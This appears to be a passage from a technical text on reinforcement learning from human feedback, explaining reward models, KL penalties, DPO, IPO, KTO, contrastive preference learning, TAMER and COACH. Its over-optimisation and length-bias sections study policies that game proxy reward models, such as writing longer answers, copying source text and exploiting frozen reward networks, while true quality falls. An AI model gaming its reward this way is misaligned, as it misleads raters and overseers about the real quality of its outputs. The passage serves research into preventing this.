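Since the policy's only action is to write the whole answer, Ouyang and colleagues call the setting a bandit environment, after the slot machines of probability theory. If a rater rejects a ten-sentence answer because of one invented fact, the comparison counts against all ten sentences, just as a rejected clip counts against all its moments. (Some later reward models score each step separately.)

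The form also assumes that raters judge the whole answer, but the first project's results make this doubtful. Its summarisation policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Raters still preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news, and they liked the first three sentences of the source even more than the policies' summaries.

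Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations: copying is an easy way to be accurate, and they instructed raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. When they checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each dataset, 26 and 29 were accurate. Neither explains why raters preferred copied text to good human summaries. The researchers suspect that some raters mainly checked for copying, because it is a quick way to confirm accuracy. The reward model may have predicted those raters' choices quite well, but the choices did not measure what the researchers wanted.

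The reward model gives each answer one score for all raters, even though the right score can depend on what raters have been told to value. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. Raters could therefore prefer an answer that helps with a dangerous request under the first instruction but reject it under the second. The researchers also note that raters had to guess what the prompt's writer wanted, and that the method aligns a model with a particular group, mostly the raters and the researchers themselves.

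Stiennon and colleagues shifted all scores so that summaries written by people averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their raters' demonstrations. The shift sets the overall average but not the arbitrary constant for each prompt, so scores for different prompts still can't be compared.

### The KL penalty

All three projects subtracted a charge from the score during training:

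$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model it started from, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is $2.3\lambda$. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, in nats. The penalty is therefore called a KL penalty.

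With the penalty, the best policy no longer puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Ziegler and colleagues give its form as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the original model writes only two answers, equally often, and their scores differ by 1. The best policy writes the better answer 73% of the time if $\lambda = 1$, 88% if $\lambda = 0.5$ and more than 99.99% if $\lambda = 0.1$. The arbitrary constant for each prompt doesn't change the best policy, because adding $c$ to the score of every answer multiplies all the terms by $e^{c/\lambda}$, which cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to one.

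According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps answers close to the kind that the reward model saw in training. In the story task, raters judged only whether a continuation was, for example, positive and happy, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They adjusted $\lambda$ during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones.

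### Over-optimisation

To test what happens when a policy moves too far, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties. Raters compared the results with summaries written by people. The summaries improved at first but then showed *over-optimisation*: they got worse while the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with raters' preferences.

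A reward model can rank almost all pairs of answers correctly and still often select a bad answer. Suppose one answer in a hundred is bad but gets the highest possible score, and the model ranks all the others correctly. A randomly chosen pair contains one of these bad answers about 2% of the time, so the model ranks about 98% of pairs correctly. But if the policy writes 100 answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, it will pick a bad one about 63% of the time.

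Measuring the effect in detail with people would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model, called the *gold* model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and used 90,000 of these pairs to train *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

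They used two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, without any further training of the policy. This moves the distribution of answers by $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats. The other method was reinforcement learning. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

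The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, $a$ sets the initial gain and $b$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-n, the peak comes at $d = a/2b$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence in nats | Gain in gold score |
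|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gain, so KL divergence is not a fair way to compare the two methods.

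Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores fell less steeply. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Four times as much new data improved the proxies, but four passes over the same data did not. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

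Two kinds of error can make the proxy differ from the gold score. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, some of the apparent gain comes from the noise. When the noise varies as much as the gold score does, the gold score rises by only half as much as the proxy. This kind of error reduces the gain in the gold score but can't make the score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the second kind, which occurs on answers unlike those in the training data, where the patterns that the proxy learned no longer hold.

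In these experiments, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but not a higher gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. The penalty can limit how far a policy moves into the region where the reward model is wrong, but it doesn't correct the model's errors there.

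Fresh comparisons can correct it. If engineers split the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of $b\,d\log k$, assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and that the distances can be added. The prediction fits the Atari results, where agents exploited frozen reward networks but not ones that kept learning. Ziegler and colleagues also found that collecting new choices during training was important for summaries, though not for the simpler story task.

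The gold model is a network of the same type as the proxies, so these curves leave out raters' errors. If the gold model had learned to reward copying, a proxy that did the same would have counted as correct.

### How many comparisons support how much optimisation

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons, a limit of $K$ nats on the divergence, and a fraction $p$ of all answers suitable for a given prompt, they prove that the gain can be at most

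$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The formula combines two limits. A policy that moves only $K$ nats cannot be selective enough to gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. The best of $n$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average. The divergence limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a lower limit wastes information while a higher one risks over-optimisation. Data has sharply diminishing returns, so raising $pM$ from a thousand to a million increases the maximum gain by only about 40%.

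In this theory, a comparison provides no information about any answer outside the pair, whereas a real reward model generalises from one text to another. Aouad and colleagues nevertheless tested the formula on real language models, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of raters and training proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it held for both noisy and noiseless comparisons.

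### The preference for longer answers

Length is the best-known feature that reward models overrate. Stiennon and colleagues tried to prevent this by using only posts whose original summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. To test their reward model, they asked raters to improve summaries with small edits. The 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people did (84.1%). When the edit made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6%.

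The trained policies wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of their advantage over models of the same size trained only on demonstrations. Some of that advantage may be deserved, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. After the researchers corrected for length, raters still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

Length is also an example of how over-optimisation can begin. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and a policy can then write answers far longer than any that raters saw. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

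*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It found that correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length than larger ones did.

### An ordinary classifier as a reward model

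The Bradley–Terry loss fits the probability of each choice, which may be more than training requires. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* argues that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, a property it calls *order consistency*. Any increasing function of the true score has this property and keeps the best answer ranked first.

An ordinary classifier can provide such an order. Engineers label every chosen answer 1 and every rejected answer 0, ignore the pairing, and train a classifier to predict the label. The classifier in effect estimates how likely an answer is to beat a typical opponent, and the log-odds of that estimate serve as the score. If half the opponents have a true score of 0 and half have a true score of 2, and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, then answers with true scores of 0, 1 and 2 win 31%, 50% and 69% of the time. Their log-odds are −0.8, 0 and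 0.8, which preserves the order but shrinks each gap from 1 to 0.8.

The shrinkage affects training with a KL penalty but not best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 7.4, and a gap of 0.8 multiplies them by 5. Engineers could compensate by lowering $\lambda$ if all gaps shrank by the same factor, but in general the factors differ. The argument is therefore stronger for choosing among finished answers than for the reinforcement learning used in InstructGPT.

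The paper tested classifiers and Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 runs across six language models, two datasets and six levels of noise in the comparisons. It concludes that the classifiers are statistically effective and more flexible, since any standard classification method works. The experiments trained small reward models on text representations from existing language models, so they are weaker evidence about the usual practice of training the whole network.

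The paper also questions the rule that raters should compare only answers to the same prompt. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so raters should make fewer mistakes. In the paper's example, raters choose correctly 67% of the time when answers vary little and 84% when the variance is ten times as large. But part of the added difference comes from the prompts. If a rater ranks a good answer to an easy question above a poor answer to a hard one, that helps little in choosing between two answers to the hard question.

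### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a widely used set in which each prompt has one chosen and one rejected answer. Later that year, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

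Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the test harder in *RewardBench 2*, using new prompts from people. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the benchmark has 1,865 cases on factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties. Except for the ties, each case has one good answer and three bad ones. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first version. The format alone should cause some of this drop, because a model that gets 80% of pairs right would rank the good answer above all three others only 51% of the time if its errors were independent. Malik and colleagues report that scores on the new benchmark correlate highly with performance in later use.

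Other benchmarks have been poor predictors of training results. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies from the same starting model. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' quality, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026), which studies reward models that write out their reasons, also found that accuracy alone was a weak predictor and that a measure that took the reasons into account did much better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark tracks the results of best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning more closely than others.

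Each of these favourable results comes from the paper that introduced the measure, so they need independent confirmation. They may also be compatible with one another. For example, a benchmark of cultural knowledge could well predict how a policy will do on cultural questions but be of little use for predicting how it will do on mathematics. An engineer choosing a reward model for a particular policy can test each candidate more directly by having it pick the best of many answers from that policy and asking raters to judge its picks.

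## The policy used as its own reward model in DPO and contrastive preference learning

InstructGPT and the projects before it trained the reward model and the policy as two separate networks. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that one network can serve as both. If training includes a KL penalty, the best policy for a reward determines that reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Contrastive preference learning also does this, for robots, but assumes that raters judge by regret.

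### From the best policy back to the reward

In this section, $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, which the previous section called $\lambda$. With its normalising constant written out, the best policy from that section is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible answers. There are far too many of them to compute this sum, but DPO doesn't need it. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

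$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from another:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right).$$

Rafailov and his co-authors replace $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and adjust its parameters to maximize the probability of the raters' choices. The loss is the same as for an ordinary reward model, except that an answer's score is now $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, called its *implicit reward*.

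Here is an example with $\beta = 0.1$. The log-probabilities are large negative numbers because a long answer multiplies many token probabilities together.

| | Log-probability under the reference model | Log-probability under the policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −45 | −40 | 0.5 |
| Rejected answer | −48 | −50 | −0.2 |

The gap is 0.7, so the model predicts the rater's choice with probability $\sigma(0.7) = 0.67$. The next update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both in proportion to the remaining probability, 0.33. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly therefore have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

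Using the policy as its own reward model does not limit which Bradley–Terry preferences DPO can represent. The DPO paper proves that, under mild assumptions, any reward can be written as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ after adding a term that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning on a fitted reward model therefore have the same optimum, and any difference in their results comes from limited data or from the training itself.

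DPO is simpler to run because the policy doesn't have to generate new answers during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for training on human feedback. Its summaries and single-turn dialogue were as good as PPO's or better.

### Unanimous raters and IPO

DPO makes the same assumptions about raters as any Bradley–Terry reward model. If a fraction $q$ of them choose A, the best fit has a reward gap of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. But in DPO the reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, so the policy must shift its log-odds between the two answers by $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. In the example, representing a 67% preference takes a shift of 7 nats, which multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by about 1,100.

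When raters unanimously prefer one answer, a Bradley–Terry model fits best if the gap between the two answers' rewards is infinite. In DPO, the probability of the rejected answer then goes to zero whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. This is common, since a pair judged by only one person always looks unanimous. With a separate reward model, engineers can stop the fit while the scores are moderate and then apply the penalty in full. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports this objection from Azar and colleagues, who argued that removing the learned reward removes an important source of regularisation, which keeps a fit from going to extremes.

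Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. IPO maximises the probability that raters prefer the policy's answer to one drawn from a fixed source $\mu$, minus a KL penalty of strength $\tau$. Its best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{p(y \succ \mu)/\tau},$$

where $p(y \succ \mu)$ is the average rate at which $y$ wins against answers from $\mu$. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the shift is always finite. Suppose $\mu$ produces only A and B, equally often, and A always beats B. Counting a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie, A wins 75% of the time and B 25%, so the shift in their log-odds is $0.5/\tau$.

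This number also appears as a target in the loss that IPO applies to each comparison:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5. The earlier pair has a difference of 7, so IPO would reduce the difference, while DPO would keep increasing it. The table gives the best shift in log-odds under each method when $\beta$ and $\tau$ are both 0.1.

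| Raters who choose A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 7 nats | 1.7 nats |
| 90% | 22 nats | 4 nats |
| 99% | 46 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 100% | No limit | 5 nats |

IPO assumes that the average win rate is the right thing to maximise, but not that each answer has a score that explains the raters' choices. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) therefore calls it free of any preference model. An answer's average win rate depends on which answers it is compared with, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the best IPO policy as an explicit function of how engineers sampled the answers. For example, suppose A beats B 60% of the time, but B beats a poor answer C 95% of the time and A beats C only 70% of the time. Counting each answer's win rate against itself as 50%, A leads B by 55% to 45% if the data contain only A and B. If all three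 appear equally often, B leads A by 62% to 60%.

The uniform target also ignores how much better one answer is than the other. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) strengthens the training signal for nearly equal pairs and weakens it for pairs with a clear winner.

Even a policy that fits the preference data perfectly may still favour the answer that raters rejected. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens in IPO whenever the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than the target shift in log-odds. If the reference model favours it by 8 nats and training shifts the log-odds by 5, the rejected answer is still about 20 times as likely as the chosen one. The same can happen in DPO when raters disagree. A 60% majority shifts the log-odds by only 4 nats, which may not outweigh the reference model's preference. The KL penalty causes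 this, so reinforcement learning with the same reward and penalty would have the same result.

Another weakness is that both losses depend only on the difference between two log-ratios. In the DPO example, the chosen answer's log-ratio could fall to −50 and the rejected answer's to −60 without changing the loss. Both answers would then be less likely than under the reference model, and the lost probability would go to answers that no rater has compared. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both IPO and DPO limit how far the ratio between the two answers' probabilities moves, but not how far each probability moves.

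### Single labels in KTO

Many companies have far more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than comparisons. DPO can't use them, as *GIFT* (2025) explains, because $Z(x)$ cancels only when there are two answers to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replaced the second answer with a reference point. Write $\ell$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of an answer and $z$ for its average over the policy's own answers (the KL divergence). With default settings, the loss for one answer is

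$$1 - \sigma(\beta(\ell - z)) \ \text{ if its label is good}, \qquad 1 - \sigma(\beta(z - \ell)) \ \text{ if its label is bad}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z = 2$, the chosen answer from the example ($\ell = 5$) has a loss of 0.43 when labelled good, and the rejected one ($\ell = -2$) has a loss of 0.40 when labelled bad. Either answer could have been labelled without the other. Computing $z$ exactly would require many new answers, so the researchers estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

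Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory it uses to model how people value outcomes. In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. They are less sensitive to further changes farther from that point, and they feel losses more strongly than gains, by a factor of about 2.25 for the median person.

KTO keeps the reference point and the declining sensitivity, but its default settings weight gains and losses equally. The recommended settings give good answers up to one and a half times the total weight of bad ones, the opposite of loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky studied gambles for money, whereas KTO applies the curve to a log-ratio that raters never see. The experiments test the resulting policies but not whether raters' labels follow the assumed curve.

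The shape of the curve affects training. If an answer with a good label is so improbable that $\beta(\ell - z) = -8$, it has almost no effect on the parameters, while a DPO pair with a gap of −8 has nearly the maximum effect. KTO therefore gives little weight to many mislabelled answers, but it may also give little weight to correct answers that are hard to learn from. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with one shaped like DPO's, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 11 points. Removing the reference point lowered the score by 4 points.

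KTO also treats disagreement between labels differently from DPO. If 60% of the labels for an answer are good, raising $\ell$ always lowers the average loss as long as $z$ stays fixed. A 60% majority and a 90% majority therefore have the same optimum under KTO, whereas DPO fits a different gap to each.

The researchers compared KTO with DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, mostly making KTO's training data by splitting each comparison into one good and one bad answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, KTO matched or exceeded DPO at every size. In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, switching from DPO to KTO raised the GSM8K score from 40.0 to 53.5, or to 50.0 when KTO was trained on only one answer per prompt. In another, KTO still did better than DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers. These results don't show how KTO would do on real thumbs-up data, because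 an answer was labelled good if it beat another one, even when both were poor. The researchers call this assumption naive.

### Contrastive preference learning for robots

Fitting the regret model was difficult for Knox and colleagues because the optimal advantages changed with every update to the reward. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoided this by reading the advantage off the policy. They used a version of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for random behaviour, with strength $\alpha$. The best policy is then somewhat random, and its probabilities determine the optimal advantages:

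$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

Substituting this into the regret model gives

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a^1_t \mid s^1_t) - \alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a^2_t \mid s^2_t)\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose a policy gives the two actions in one clip probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the two actions in another 0.1 and 0.4. With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, the sums are −0.9 and −3.2, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the first clip with probability 0.91. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions match the raters' choices.

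This form also removes the undetermined constant that could make an agent walk in circles forever, because adding 1.5 to every advantage would multiply every probability by the same factor, and the probabilities would no longer sum to one. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method recovers the optimal policy given unlimited comparisons from raters who judge by regret.

DPO is nearly a special case of contrastive preference learning. When the clips being compared are single answers to the same prompt, regret and reward predict the same choices, and replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty gives DPO's formula.

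Limited data cause the problem described above for DPO and IPO. Suppose a robot has three possible actions and raters compare only two of them, preferring each equally often. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fit the comparisons perfectly, but so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected clip's sum by a number below one, 0.5 in most of their experiments. Raising the probability of all the actions in the data then lowers the loss, so training discourages a high probability for the action that nobody compared.

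Contrastive preference learning was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button and picking an object out of a bin. The preference data compared 64-step clips from partly trained policies. The main baseline learned a reward model, then used it to train a policy with an established offline reinforcement learning algorithm. With 10,000 comparisons of 20,000 clips, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks when policies received the positions of the arm and objects. When they received camera images instead, the two methods were about equal on most tasks. With 2,500 clips and a comparison for every pair, contrastive preference learning did better on four of the image tasks and tied on another. Its training from images took 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the baseline, and it used less than a quarter as many parameters.

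A program made all these comparisons by estimating regret, so the results support the algorithm but not the assumption that people judge by regret. The researchers also used human comparisons from *Preference Transformer*, with 100 or 500 per dataset. To get enough comparisons, they trained a separate model to predict the raters' choices and used it to label many more. The table gives average scores for two simulated walking robots.

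| Method | Walker, medium and expert runs | Walker, replayed runs | Hopper, medium and expert runs | Hopper, replayed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless reward model | 99.9 | 71.6 | 88.6 | 60.2 |
| Preference Transformer | 110.2 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 78.9 |
| Contrastive preference learning | 109.2 | 48.3 | 109.1 | 72.4 |

Contrastive preference learning was clearly the best method on one dataset and clearly the worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that it did poorly on the second because the rater followed rules planned in advance instead of judging by regret, but they did not test this.

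### Implicit and explicit rewards on unfamiliar answers

After DPO training, engineers can use the implicit reward to rank answers from any source, as they would with an explicit reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the two by training both kinds from the same six language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. They differed only in the score, which came from a scalar head in the explicit models and from the log-ratio in the implicit ones. The table gives the average percentage of test pairs that each kind ranked correctly.

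| Training data | Test answers | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar to the training data | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar to the training data | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

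Explicit reward models generalized much better to new wording. Razin and colleagues attribute this to how training changes each score. Raising an answer's explicit score also raises the scores of answers with similar representations, which often have similar meanings. An implicit score depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising one token's probability lowers those of others in the same position. If training makes "certainly" more likely as the first word of an answer, it mainly lowers the probabilities of likely alternatives such as "definitely", so an answer with the same meaning can lose reward.

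In a small experiment, explicit and implicit reward models were trained to prefer four sentences expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement. Both ranked the original sentences perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far below chance.

They also tested another explanation, that an implicit model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The test used routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. Implicit models recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than explicit ones, but could not produce a single correct route. Recognition only requires the model to make correct routes more probable than the reference model does, and their probability can grow many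 times over and still be very small.

However, implicit models were ahead by 10 points when models were trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open, so their findings do not support a general rule that explicit models generalise better. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, an implicit reward from a DPO-trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 55.4 on average, while four explicit models of about the same size scored between 61.9 and 70.0. These models had different training data, so the gap may not come from the form of the reward.

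*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues that an implicit reward avoids the problem of unfamiliar answers because it stays aligned with the policy throughout training. The implicit reward does change with the policy, but standard DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons. As the policy moves towards answers that raters never saw, the implicit reward for those answers is as much a guess as an explicit model's would be. The earlier research on over-optimisation found that it also occurs in methods without a separate reward model.

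## Numerical ratings instead of comparisons in TAMER, COACH and HelpSteer2

A rater can also score a single piece of behaviour without comparing it to another. Some of the earliest work on learning from people used such scores. A trainer watched a robot or simulated agent and pressed one button for praise and another for punishment. Some chatbot reward models also learn from ratings, usually on a five-point scale. A score can carry more information than a choice between two options, but the designer has to decide what it measures. Praise might mean that an action was good, or only that it was better than the agent's usual behaviour.

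### Praise as a label in TAMER

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". TAMER learns a function $\hat h(s,a)$ that predicts the signal the trainer will give for action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal. Knox later proposed the regret model.

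The agent does not add up predicted praise over time. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the signal is a complete judgement of the action. This reduces reinforcement learning to ordinary regression. If the prediction is a weighted sum of features $\phi(s,a)$, a signal $h$ changes the weights by

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - w \cdot \phi(s,a)\big)\,\phi(s,a),$$

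where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the trainer gives no signal, the weights stay as they are, because the trainer may be distracted or may have stopped training.

People need time to react, and a fast agent will have moved on before the trainer presses the button. TAMER therefore spreads each signal over recent moments. The designer chooses a probability density $f$ for the trainer's delay, and a moment that lasted from $t_i$ to $t_{i-1}$ seconds ago receives the share

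$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx.$$

One of Knox and Stone's tasks was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build speed. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses the button just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The update then uses the average of the features, weighted by these shares.

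Nineteen people trained agents with TAMER for Mountain Car and nine for Tetris. The Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. Methods that search directly for a good policy eventually clear hundreds of thousands of lines, but the two that Knox and Stone compared had learned almost nothing after 100 games. In Mountain Car, TAMER did better than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the first five attempts and about as well after that. The five best trainers' agents stayed ahead throughout, while the five worst trainers' ended up somewhat behind.

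### Praise as an advantage in COACH

TAMER assumes that the trainer's signal depends only on the state and the action. Knox and Stone suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 (severe punishment) and 50 (generous praise).

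The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two attempts it was bad (the dog crossed the forbidden squares), alright (it took a detour) or good (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third attempt the dog always took the detour, so everyone judged the same first step. The table gives the average feedback for that step and the sign the feedback should have if people judge an action by its advantage over the dog's usual behaviour.

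| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback | Sign of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | Negative |

Feedback clearly depended on what the dog had done before, which contradicts TAMER's assumption, but it did not fully match the advantage. Repeating a usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet participants punished the dog for it, and their feedback did not differ reliably from what they gave a dog that had got worse. They may have judged the dog partly against its past behaviour and partly against the shortest route.

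MacGlashan and colleagues nevertheless consider the advantage a good model of feedback, and they built their method, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), on it. This is the advantage over the current policy, whereas the regret model uses the advantage over the best one. A common way to improve a policy is to make each action more or less likely in proportion to an estimate of its advantage. COACH uses the trainer's signal $f$ as that estimate:

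$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

COACH uses the trainer's feedback in place of a reward model. If that feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum.

This interpretation also helps explain some habits of good animal trainers. As an agent learns to choose an action nearly every time, the action's advantage falls toward zero, so the trainer can gradually stop praising it. A trainer can also praise a mediocre action when the agent usually does worse, then punish the same action once the agent has learned a better one.

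### When the designer picks the wrong reading

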